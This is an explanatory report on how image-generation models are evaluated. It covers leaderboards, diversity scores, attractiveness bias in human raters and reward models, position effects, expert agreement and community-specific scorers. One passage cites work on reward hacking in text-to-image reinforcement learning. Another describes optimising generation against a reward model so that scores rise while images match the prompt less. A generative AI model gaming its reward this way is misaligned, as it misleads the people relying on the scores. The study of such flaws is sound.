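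One picture per prompt also can't show whether a model fails at random or always on the same prompts. A model that fails on a random 10% of attempts and a model that always fails on 10% of prompts will both fail in about 10% of single-picture tests. With four attempts per prompt, the first model produces nothing usable for one prompt in 10,000, while the second produces nothing usable for one in ten, however many more attempts the user makes. Votes also leave out refusals, because a comparison needs two pictures. BudgetPixel counts refusals separately, and reports that GPT Image 2 had a technical failure rate of 0.7% and refused 26 prompts.

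The sameness that made model A dull is an advantage in a series. In a 12-page picture book, for example, the heroine must have the same face and boots on every page. If a model gets her right 90% of the time, independently on each page, the chance that all 12 pages are correct is only 28%, so evaluators have to judge the whole book to test for consistency.

### Asking people about variety

Raters judge which of two sets of pictures is more varied more accurately when they are told which attribute to compare. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested this on sets where the right answer was known. With four pictures in each set, people asked only which set was more varied were right 30% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 82.5% when the question named an attribute, such as the colour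 of apples.

With eight pictures in each set, naming the attribute brought accuracy only to 53.3%. When the researchers also asked people to count the different colours, or other variations in the named attribute, before answering, accuracy reached 77.9%. In their main study of five models, agreement between raters was above 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, far higher than is usual for judgements of appeal, which depend much more on taste than counting colours does. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, and DALL·E 3 clearly beat only the weak Imagen 2.5.

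When raters are asked about variety in a named attribute, someone has to choose the attribute, and users may want different ones. Khanuja and colleagues showed users pictures of people at a table with laptops and books. One user wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third wanted their ethnicity to vary. A model could give one of these users the variety they wanted and not the other two. The researchers' system asks the user what should vary and then writes several versions of the prompt accordingly. To test it, they had raters score sets of four images for the requested kind of variation and for match with the prompt. They counted how often a set won on variety, and how often it did so while matching the prompt at least as well as the other set.

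The stricter count matters because a ruined picture adds variety. The same is true of the Vendi score, a common automatic measure. It starts from a table of how similar each picture is to every other, divides the table by the number of pictures, and takes its eigenvalues, $\lambda_k$:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \lambda_k \log \lambda_k\right)$$

The Vendi score is roughly the number of different pictures in a set. For four pictures, the score is about 1.2 if every pair has a similarity of 0.95, and about 2.9 if the similarity is 0.5. The melted lighthouse would raise model B's score because it looks unlike the other pictures. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the Vendi score, at its best, matched people's verdicts about 65% of the time, or 80% for models that differed more.

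### Showcase grids

Grids of hand-picked pictures mostly show what a model can do at its best, even when they cover many prompts. *Imagen 3* presents 24 pictures as a showcase, and none of their prompts specifies an exact count above three. In the team's own counting test, the model's accuracy was 51.6 percentage points lower for five objects than for one.

Picking the best of several attempts hides even large differences between models. In ten attempts, a model that produces a good picture one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one, and a model that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance. If developers fill a 24-picture grid with the best of ten attempts at each prompt, the weaker model will produce about 21 good pictures and the better one all 24. The developers can then replace the three prompts that failed with easier ones.

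A showcase is still useful for seeing a model's range of styles and its best quality. It would be far more informative if it also gave the number of attempts behind each picture or included a row of the model's first attempts.

### Category boards and rubrics

Public leaderboards now split their results by subject. In January 2026 Arena introduced seven categories, including portraits, 3D work, commercial design and text rendering. Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits. FLUX.2-dev was strong in commercial design, art and text rendering, but weak in portraits. Someone using the overall ranking to choose a model for headshots would underrate Qwen-Image-2512 and overrate FLUX.2-dev.

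Rankings in narrow categories are less certain because they rest on fewer votes. On a portraits board that Arena (2026) dated 9 April, one Alibaba model had 1,186 votes and a margin of error of 16 points, so its rank could have been anywhere from 10th to 25th. Artificial Analysis combines ten uses with nine abilities, making 90 categories. Its September leader had 13,645 votes, or about 152 per category on average, so its win rate for app screens with complicated layouts, for example, has a standard error of about four percentage points.

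Arena's categories overlap, so a model that does well on both portraits and photorealistic pictures is partly getting credit twice for the same success. More categories also give each model more chances to come first. If five equally good models competed in seven separate categories, each would have a 79% chance of topping at least one by luck. A claim to lead one category means more if the developer named that category before seeing the votes. Microsoft AI highlighted a 91-point gain in text rendering for MAI-Image-2.6, but it also reported the overall gain of 79 points and said that every category had improved, which is fairer than quoting only the largest gain.

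Rubrics, the written criteria that OpenAI recommends, address the question more than the prompts. Somebody has to write the criteria for each task, and a rubric won't catch a fault that nobody thought to list. It also doesn't measure which of two acceptable pictures people would rather look at. Using a rubric doesn't automatically solve the problem of relying on single pictures, either. The sample code in OpenAI's guide can generate several images for a prompt, but its grader scores only the first.

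## Which features of an image win votes for reasons other than quality?

Even with good prompts and a clear question, raters may not answer the question they were asked. When asked which of two portraits has fewer defects, for example, they may pick the prettier face. The evidence for this is strongest for faces. It is weaker for colour, detail and most other features, where much of it comes from reward models or studies of text.

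### Attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces. The instructions said all the faces were AI-generated, but two in every set were photographs of celebrities. The researchers revealed this afterwards.

The photographs were included to separate the effect of beauty from that of image quality. If a generator's attractive faces also have fewer defects, raters may prefer them for either reason. Photographs have no generation defects, so a rater who consistently ranks the more attractive of two photographed faces higher for "fidelity" is probably responding to its attractiveness.

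Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. For each set, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked of the two photographs from that of the higher-ranked one. They averaged these differences for each participant, so that each person counted once.

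Participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, whether they were asked to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). These p-values are strong evidence that the tendency exists, but they don't measure its size. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), though the evidence for this difference is weaker. The researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.056.

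Faces rated as more familiar did not rank significantly higher, so there was no clear evidence that participants favoured the celebrities they recognised in the photographs. Faces rated as more trustworthy tended to rank higher, though the evidence for this was weaker than for attractiveness.

The main weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces. Someone who has just put a face first may call it attractive to be consistent. Ratings from a separate group would avoid this. The photographs may also have differed in lighting or retouching, although none carried the "blurry" label in the original collection. Mannering and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Makowski and colleagues that did not ask for rankings. Its participants saw real faces briefly, classified each as real or generated, and more often judged the attractive ones to be real.

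### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard of photographs against generated faces. From each set they picked the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face, and counted whichever the participant had ranked higher as the winner. Both sides started at 1,500 Elo points, and the researchers ran the matches in 10,000 random orders. They then reversed the selection, picking the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face.

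| Instruction | Attractive generated faces against plainer photographs | Attractive photographs against plainer generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Generated faces lead by 117 | Generated faces lead by 3 |
| Aesthetic preference | Generated faces lead by 131 | Photographs lead by 24 |
| Both combined | Generated faces lead by 124 | Photographs lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points predicts a win rate of about 67%, and a lead of 12 points predicts about 52%. But the attractiveness gap was also larger in the first selection, where the generated faces averaged 67.9 and the photographs 34.1, a difference of 33.8 points. The gap was only 9.8 points in the reverse selection, so a smaller lead was to be expected.

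A straight line through the two combined results gives about three Elo points for each point of attractiveness and puts generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead when both sides are equally attractive. A line can be fitted to any two results, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that participants did not see the photographs as better images. That weakens the paper's claim that attractiveness can override fidelity, because if the generated faces looked as real as the photographs, there was little difference in fidelity to override. A detection program rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but such programs may use traces that people can't see.

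The ratings have a standard error of 0.6 points, but this covers only the variation from shuffling the matches. A different group of 47 people could produce a noticeably different lead. The selection also used attractiveness ratings from people who had already ranked the faces, which may have inflated the lead. Mannering and colleagues say the simulation demonstrates a vulnerability and does not measure how distorted existing leaderboards are.

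A real leaderboard can be distorted this way only if some generators produce more attractive faces than others. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, found large differences. They had 550 US adults rate 1,374 faces from 1 to 7. The prompts named occupations and ethnic or national groups but never mentioned beauty. Photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators in the comparison scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

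The highest and lowest of those generators are 1.72 points apart, which is 29% of the scale's length, compared with 34% for the larger gap in the simulation. Some real pairs may therefore differ almost as much as the simulated competitors did. Others differ little. GPT Image 2 was 1.81 points above the photographs, and Midjourney v8 was 1.62 above. Alvero and colleagues did not ask which images were better, so their study doesn't show how many votes the attractive faces would win.

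Most prompts don't ask for a portrait, which dilutes the effect. Suppose three prompts in ten produce a prominent face, and a model wins 67% of those comparisons because its faces are more attractive. If it wins half of the rest, its overall win rate is

$$0.3 \times 67\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 55.1\%$$

or a lead of about 36 Elo points. In November 2026, Arena's top two image models were only 23 points apart.

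### Reward models and beauty

Reward models learn from votes, so they could learn the same preference. To test this, Mannering and colleagues used editing software on 100 celebrity photographs to change one attribute at a time, such as paleness, a moustache or attractiveness. They edited 40 attributes at four strengths each, which produced 16,000 images, and measured how closely each model's score followed the strength of each edit.

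Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score in four of the five reward models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). In ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. It was not among the top five attributes for CLIP, which was not trained on preference votes. Several of these reward models started out as CLIP, so the votes probably account for the difference.

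The editing software may have changed more than the intended attribute, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. HPSv3 was the only one of the five whose training included real images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections, which corresponds to only about 12% of the variation in the scores.

ImageReward's bias may be weaker because of how its votes were collected. Its raters described each image and gave it numerical scores before ranking it, and their instructions stressed prompt alignment, fidelity and harmlessness. PickScore's raters just clicked the image they preferred. This fits the result for the two instructions in the face-ranking study, but the reward models also differ in design, so the wording of the instructions may not fully explain the difference in bias.

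Mannering and colleagues compare two generated faces. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, made an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, while GPT Image 2 made an unattractive version with no obvious defects. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older model's face higher. The researchers built this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

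### Correcting the scores or the votes

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the effect from reward-model scores. If *S* is the original score and *A* is a program's estimate of the face's attractiveness, the corrected score is

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They chose the two constants to minimise

$$\lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second, the mutual information, measures how much can be inferred about a face's corrected score from its attractiveness. A larger λ gives more weight to removing that link.

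They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. In HPSv3's scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

This correction does not yet fix a leaderboard, because the researchers fitted the constants separately for each generator. The best β₁ leaves a generator's average score unchanged, since this makes the first term smaller without affecting the second. The correction reduces the advantage of a generator's prettier faces over its plainer ones, but a generator whose faces are all attractive keeps its high average. A fair comparison would require the same two constants for every generator.

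The correction also depends on the program that estimates attractiveness. Alvero and colleagues tested three similar programs, two of which relied on the same photograph collections as this one. The programs' estimates correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.61. On average, the programs' scores for images from three recent commercial generators were no higher than for photographs, although people rated the generated images as more attractive.

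Reducing the bias in the votes themselves would be better. Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference takes no extra effort and seems to help somewhat. Slower participants showed less bias in the face-ranking study, but the link was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether a minimum viewing time, like the one Artificial Analysis imposes, would make much difference.

### What goes with a high overall rating

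The attractiveness of a face is only one possible influence on votes. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared six attributes with overall ratings. Aesthetics, style, composition, anatomy and freedom from artifacts correlated strongly with the ratings, while the presence of the requested objects correlated only weakly.

These correlations don't measure how much weight people give to each attribute, because they partly reflect how the questions were worded. Parthasarathy and colleagues asked which image was "aesthetically better", which is close to asking which image the rater liked, so a strong correlation with the overall rating is unsurprising. The question about objects was much more factual.

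The same person also gave all seven ratings for each pair. A rater who likes the lighting in a picture may rate its anatomy higher too, without looking closely at the hands. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Google avoided some of it in its Imagen 3 study by asking each question separately.

The result for objects may also be weak because the two images in a pair often contained the same objects. If both images show the requested cat and hat, the rater marks them equal on objects and chooses between them for another reason. A missing cat could still decide the vote. The study therefore doesn't show that people ignore the prompt. Google's overall ratings also closely followed its alignment ratings.

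### Colour, contrast and detail

Developers often say that people vote for vivid, polished pictures. The available evidence on this is less direct than an experiment that asked people to choose between an image and a copy with only its saturation raised.

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) measured colour and contrast in a collection each of AI-generated and human-made images. The average strength of colour was almost the same, at 19.7 and 19.1, but local contrast in brightness was nearly 50% higher in the AI images, at 6.8 against 4.6. Contrast therefore separated these two collections much better than colour did. The comparison does not show which images people would choose.

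Excess saturation has causes other than votes, since Lee and colleagues had to correct it in Krea's model before preference tuning began. Black Forest Labs says that FLUX.1 Krea [dev], whose training aimed to avoid oversaturated textures, performed about as well as the commercial FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. A model evidently doesn't need oversaturated textures to do well in such tests. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how saturation alone affects votes.

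Reward models give conflicting evidence about which features win votes. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, used nine of them to train generators that fill in missing parts of pictures. Judging from examples, they concluded that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright light, vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while PickScore tends to do the opposite. Both models were trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices, so their disagreement suggests that people don't always prefer more colour.

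The right amount of vibrancy may depend on how vibrant a generator's images already are. Shen and colleagues found that the scoring model PickScore suited BrushNet, which already makes vibrant images, and that HPSv2 suited FLUX.1 Fill, which makes plainer ones. They used GPT-4 as the judge for much of this comparison, and on one of the two test sets the difference for FLUX.1 Fill was only about half a point out of 100. Averaging the rankings of all nine scoring models gave more balanced results than using a single one.

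The evidence on blur is mostly assertion. *The rise of opinionated models* quotes Krea as saying that LAION Aesthetics, a program many developers use to select training images, favours women, bright images, soft textures and blurred backgrounds. The face-editing experiment offers some support for the claim about women. The program's scores rose with blond hair and earrings and fell with a moustache. Krea's engineers also say that quality filters mark down blurry pictures. The two claims about blur can both be true, since a picture can have a sharp face and a blurred background, but neither is a measurement of how people vote.

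A cheerful mood may help an image win votes. Mannering and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues in which automated reward models gave lower scores to negative facial expressions. People may well share that preference, but a reward model's scores can't show that they do.

Higher resolution could win votes because a larger image looks sharper when a rater zooms in. The advantage mostly disappears if the site shrinks both images to fit a phone. This explanation is plausible, but neither the face-ranking study nor Parthasarathy's team tested how resolution affects votes. Evaluators can remove the difference by showing both images at the same size, but this also hides a benefit that matters to anyone who wants to print a poster.

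### Position and order

At least one study has directly measured how position affects people's choices between generated images. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people who made 1,800 choices between images placed randomly on the left and right. Participants chose the left image 50.1% of the time, and the image they looked at first did not predict which one they picked.

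The researchers attribute the even split between left and right to the design, but random placement can't stop someone from always choosing the left image. The split is therefore fairly good evidence against a large average bias toward either side, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points if the choices were independent. Some people could still lean left while others lean right, and tired arena visitors may behave differently from laboratory volunteers.

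Studies of text show a small effect of position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that people preferred the second of two written responses by a margin of 5.1%. The later response may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If one of two equally good image models were always shown second, a margin of that size would give it a lead of about 18 Elo points.

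AI judges can be much more sensitive to an image's position. *TASTE* (2026) tested six of them on generated graphic designs and found position-bias rates of 0.37 to 0.91 for colour harmony and 0.28 to 0.79 for overall aesthetic preference. In *EditReward* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 55.28% of the time when the better image was always on the left and 50.16% when it was always on the right. These figures are a reason to show AI judges each pair in both orders, but they don't show that people have the same bias.

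Earlier images can also affect how people judge later ones. Alvero and colleagues cite psychology experiments from the 1980s in which people gave lower attractiveness ratings after seeing highly attractive faces. In their own experiment, 570 US adults assessed job candidates. Those who had seen candidates with attractive AI-generated faces then rated an identical set of real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

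That experiment used generated images, but it measured opinions about job candidates rather than picture quality. If the effect carries over to judgments of picture quality, a plain portrait will do worse after ten glamorous ones than after ten landscapes. Showing the prompts in a different order to each rater would spread this disadvantage across the models.

### Defects missed at a glance

A model can also win votes because raters overlook its mistakes. The eye-tracking study by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests this could easily happen. Participants had no time limit and took 11 seconds per choice on average, but they looked at the image they chose for only about 2.3 seconds and the other for 2.1, with around ten fixations on each. The researchers did not check whether anyone looked at a defect, and they had removed pairs with severe defects.

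People can miss faults even when asked about them directly. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered simple 3D images of human bodies, half of them with joints in abnormal positions. Their human evaluator classified 78.2% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. These were renderings with a fixed camera, so the error rate for extra fingers in a generated photograph could be very different.

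*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used reward models failed to penalise structural defects. This could be because voters overlooked such defects, but the models may also be poor at detecting them.

Defects that raters miss could change the result of a comparison. Suppose model A malforms a hand in 20% of its images, and model B never does. Raters choose B whenever they notice a malformed hand, and otherwise choose A 55% of the time because its lighting is nicer. If they notice every malformed hand, A wins 0.8 × 55%, or 44%, of comparisons. If they notice only half, A wins 0.9 × 55%, or 49.5%, which is nearly a tie, even though users who print A's images will later find the defects the raters missed.

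### Is a preferred feature simply quality?

One could object that most of this is not bias, because if people like attractive faces and rich detail, pictures with those features are better and a vote for them is correct.

Visual appeal can be a legitimate reason to prefer an image. Someone who wants a pretty picture for a birthday card has no reason to discount its prettiness. The participants who ranked faces by aesthetic preference were following instructions, so their choices aren't evidence of a mistake. Missed defects are different because a rater who noticed them might have voted the other way.

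The objection fails when the claim is about fidelity. Two unblurred photographs are equally real whoever is in them, so a rater who ranks the one with the more attractive person higher for fidelity is judging attractiveness instead. A developer who cites such votes as evidence that a model makes fewer errors may have shown only that it generates more attractive people.

HPSv2.1 can favor attractive faces even when the prompt asks for unattractive ones. Mannering and colleagues gave generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise over 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. With the generator PixArt-α, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward a match with the prompt, but its scores rose as the faces matched the prompt less. In a smaller test with 300 faces,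 61 changed from male to female and only three changed the other way, according to a classifier.

Some prompts, such as "a nurse", don't specify how the face should look, and an attractive one may suit a clinic's brochure. But "a nurse at the end of a double shift" calls for someone who looks tired, so a radiant face with perfect skin is a worse match, even if it wins the vote. Glowing colours are likewise a worse match for a harbour on a wet November morning.

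Developers can check how much a model's lead depends on faces by calculating its win rate separately for prompts with and without people. If it leads only on prompts with people, the reason could be attractive faces, but it could also be better hands. A second group of raters can look for defects in the same images to help distinguish these explanations.

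## Do professionals, ordinary viewers and different groups agree?

A win rate averages over raters, so it can hide disagreement between them. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Every rater might find the two models similar and pick A six times in ten, or 60% of raters might love A's rich colours and always pick it while the other 40% hate them and always pick B. In the second case, a developer who withdraws B takes away the model that 40% of raters prefer.

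### Reading the votes rater by rater

An evaluator who keeps each rater's votes can tell these situations apart. Suppose each rater judges 20 pairs of images. If every rater has a 60% chance of picking A each time, about three quarters of them will pick A between 10 and 14 times, and about one in 27,000 will pick it all 20 times. On the divided panel, every rater picks A either 20 times or never.

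Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. For example, 60% of raters might pick A in 80% of comparisons and the rest in 30%, which again comes to 60% overall. If *p* is a rater's own chance of picking A and *n* is the number of pairs each rater judges, the variance of the raters' individual win rates is

$$\frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{n} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The term divided by *n* is chance variation, which shrinks as each rater judges more pairs, leaving Var(*p*), the real difference between people. With 20 pairs each, the individual win rates on this panel have a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, compared with the 11 expected if everyone had the same 60% chance.

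Google's raters each supplied about 50 ratings to a study, which is enough to check whether groups of raters prefer different models. If every rater had the same 60% chance of preferring one model over another, about 95% of them would have individual win rates for that model between 46% and 74%, so a cluster of raters outside that range would reveal a split. A visitor to a public arena may compare the same two models only once, which makes this check impossible there.

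Krippendorff's alpha can't distinguish a panel split 60/40 between raters with firm, opposing tastes from a panel where everyone picks A at random six times in ten. On both panels, two raters chosen at random agree on a pair 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time, so alpha is about 0. Showing the same people the same pairs again does separate the panels, because raters with firm tastes repeat their choices and random voters repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

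Research on aesthetics divides people's preferences into shared taste, which they have in common, and private taste, which is stable but personal. Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, give some idea of the size of private taste. They discuss a benchmark of more than 250,000 photographs, each labelled high or low quality according to its average rating. Citing earlier work, they say that up to 30% of the benchmark's rankings may conflict with any one user's taste. This upper figure concerns ordinary photographs, but it suggests that even a well-measured average can be a poor guide for some people.

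### Three panels of professionals

One might expect professionals to agree more than the public does. Recent tests with them found anything from substantial agreement to very little.

The *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* tests whether AI models can judge beauty. It has 400 sets of about three images each, covering fine art, photography and illustration, and the images in each set have matching subject matter. Ten experts judged each set independently, and their consensus determined which images counted as best and worst. Human experts identified both correctly in 68.9% of sets, compared with 26.5% for the best AI system.

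Since the experts' consensus defines the right answer, the 68.9% mainly measures how much experts agree with one another. Guessing among three images would get both choices right one time in six, so these experts clearly have a good deal of taste in common. But about three times in ten, an expert differed from the consensus on at least one of the two choices.

Some disagreement between experts comes from how evaluators ask them to judge images. In a preliminary study, eight experts scored images one at a time and also ranked them by comparing them directly. They agreed substantially more about the best and worst images when ranking. The order implied by their scores also matched their own direct comparisons poorly.

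In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) studied how professionals judge work in progress. They recruited 28 freelance creatives from 13 countries through Contra, a freelance network, to judge five kinds of output, including still images for advertisements and for brands. Five people judged each kind. They saw the prompt but not the models' names, chose between outputs in pairs, and then scored each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal.

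The prompts followed a designer's workflow. Ideation prompts asked for new directions, mockup prompts developed one of them, and refinement prompts requested specific corrections. The win rates for advertising images changed considerably along the way:

| Model | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 51% | 63% | 39% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 46% | 35% | 58% |
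| Flux 2 Pro | 45% | 36% | 46% |
| *Agreement between raters (Kendall's W)* | *0.345* | *0.436* | *0.549* |

Kendall's W is 1 when all raters rank the models identically. Five people ranking at random would have an average W of about 0.2, so if each figure compares five raters, agreement at the ideation stage was weak. Agreement rose as the criteria became easier to check, and the share of comments mentioning typography rose from 3% to about 34%.

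For website landing pages, however, agreement fell, with W dropping from 0.484 to 0.333. Once all the models produced pages that worked, the raters relied on personal preference. Agreement in the benchmark was also higher on prompt adherence than on visual appeal. One reviewer called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

Five people are too few to represent a profession. If four of them split their votes evenly and the fifth always chooses the same model, that model wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to the same 70-point lead. Each stage also used only about six prompts for advertising images. Seedream's rise from 35% to 58% is too large to be just luck in the voting, but it could partly reflect which prompts were used.

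According to Rebules, the 13 professionals in Everypixel's blind test preferred real photographs to GPT Image 2's images for photographic plausibility 51.7% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Everypixel says that people stop agreeing once image models become good enough. That is plausible, but a result near 50% doesn't demonstrate it. Seven professionals might consistently prefer the photographs and six the generated images, or all 13 might be unable to tell the difference. A table of each professional's votes would distinguish between these explanations.

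### What expertise adds

The published results of these tests come only from professionals, so they can't show whether ordinary viewers would have chosen differently. In the closest comparison on generated images, by Parthasarathy and colleagues, college students and AI researchers gave similar ratings, but neither group consisted of artists or designers. The University of Washington group behind the *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* could provide a better comparison. It has opened a public arena where visitors also pick the best and worst images, according to ACTION, an AI project hosted at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Giving visitors the same sets as the experts would directly test whether the two groups agree.

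Professionals may be better at finding defects, but there is little evidence for this. Hopkins and colleagues found high agreement about illegible text and broken visual hierarchy (a layout that doesn't direct attention to what matters). Anyone can see that a headline is gibberish, but a designer is probably quicker to notice that the headline and the small print compete for attention. Without a lay group, the study couldn't measure how much quicker.

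Expertise more plausibly helps in judging whether an image suits its purpose. One reviewer in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* praised a jewellery picture for leaving enough room for overlays, such as a price or a slogan. Someone asked only which picture is prettier has no reason to think of that. In Everypixel's smaller test in May, four professionals judged GPT Image 2's work ready for production without retouching in nine of 13 categories, a judgement that also depends on knowing what production requires.

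An image can easily look good without suiting its context. *AesCanvas* (2026) found this when it tested AI models on whether images fitted a given context. The correct answer was yes in 111 of 291 yes-or-no cases (38%). Four models specialised in judging aesthetics answered yes in 59% to 77% of cases, often accepting pictures that looked fine but didn't fit. The strongest commercial models were too strict, answering yes in 21% to 30%. These results are for AI models, but a human rater who hasn't been told the context could make the same mistake as the specialised models.

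It is less clear that training gives professionals a distinct taste. If it did, they should agree with one another about visual appeal more than Hopkins and colleagues' raters did. Some expert panels report very high agreement. In *ArtiMuse* (2026), whose annotators included photographers, calligraphers and ink painters, a measure of agreement beyond chance reached 0.82, but the researchers had first filtered out ratings that deviated strongly from the others. This filtering removes careless ratings, but it can also remove sincere ratings from experts who see the picture differently.

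For a developer, the choice of raters depends on the product. Professionals judge packaging mockups better because they know what will go wrong at the printer. For birthday cards, a sample of people who buy them is at least as good and much cheaper.

### Votes in English and German

Comparing groups is harder than comparing models because two groups rarely judge the same pictures. For *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) ran a public arena where visitors chose English or German and then compared pictures of people in various occupations. Visitors voted separately on image quality, prompt alignment and bias, defined as how the mix of genders and ethnicities compared with what they expected in society. The arena collected 459 comparisons in a month, 251 in English and 208 in German.

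The ranking for image quality was the same in English and German, with FLUX.1-dev first, followed by Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and DALL·E 3. A fifth model, Playground v2.5, was tested only in English, where it came fourth, ahead of DALL·E 3. For prompt alignment, the German ranking was almost the reverse of the English one. DALL·E 3 was last in English and first in German, while Midjourney was second in English and last in German.

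The reversal probably has little to do with taste. DALL·E 3 automatically rewrites prompts and translates German ones into English, and Klassert and colleagues think this improved its German results. The models also made separate images for each language, so the English and German voters saw different pictures. A proper test of taste would show both groups the same images and translate only the prompt.

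The agreement on quality is also weak evidence. In English there were only about 25 comparisons for each pair of models, which gives a standard error of around ten percentage points. People who chose German on the website weren't necessarily German. Klassert and colleagues collected no personal information, to protect the voters, so the data can't be used to compare voters by sex or age.

Age could well matter, since Goree and colleagues point to research suggesting that taste changes throughout life. Publishing raters' backgrounds, as Google did when it listed 71 nationalities, is a start, but it doesn't show whether Polish and South African raters, for example, prefer different models. That requires calculating win rates separately for each nationality.

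### Pictures of people, judged by those people

Groups may differ most over pictures of themselves. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with three disability organisations. Two are in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature. The third is in the US and is for little people, as many Americans of short stature call themselves. Each had already collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. The organisation for people with vision impairments, for example, wanted to see blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

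The researchers used descriptions from these collections to generate new images. A leader chosen by each community rated the images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a model, called a Community Scorer, to predict that leader's ratings. They then tested it on images from new prompts, alongside several general-purpose scores. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a score puts the images in the same order as the leader and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

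| Automatic score | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Little people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.50 means that the score's ordering matches the leader's for about three in four pairs of images, while a τ of 0.02 means that it matches for barely more than half. HPSv2 was therefore almost useless for predicting what the leader of the Kenyan short-stature organisation would approve of.

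The result shows that a high score for general preference is weak evidence that a community will feel well represented. It doesn't show that HPSv2 failed at its own task, because the voters whose choices trained it were answering a different question from the leaders. The Community Scorers' advantage over LLaVAScore, which uses a language model to rate how well the image matches the prompt, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

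Each scorer also depends on one person. The leaders had consulted their communities at length, and the researchers treated them as authorised to speak for the group. That is defensible, but it means the study can't show how much members disagree. When the leader of the vision-impairment organisation rated images again, agreement between the two rounds was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The leaders also found it hard to separate representation from image quality, so some ratings may reflect how appealing the images were.

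### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

A small group's taste can have wide influence when it is built into a program. Developers used scores from the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to choose training images for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers also use it to grade generated images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined which images the predictor scores highly and where the preferences behind those scores came from.

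In a collection of about 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had scored at 4.5 or more, only about 625,000, or one in 1,900, reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to reach it, and images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. This supports Krea's complaint that the predictor favours pictures of women.

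Taylor and colleagues also used the predictor to score about 330,000 artworks. Among nearly 250,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 35 of the 2,289 European paintings reached the threshold of 6.5, but none of the 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas or the 13,054 Islamic works did. In a second collection, of mostly modern art, 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès scored above the threshold, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

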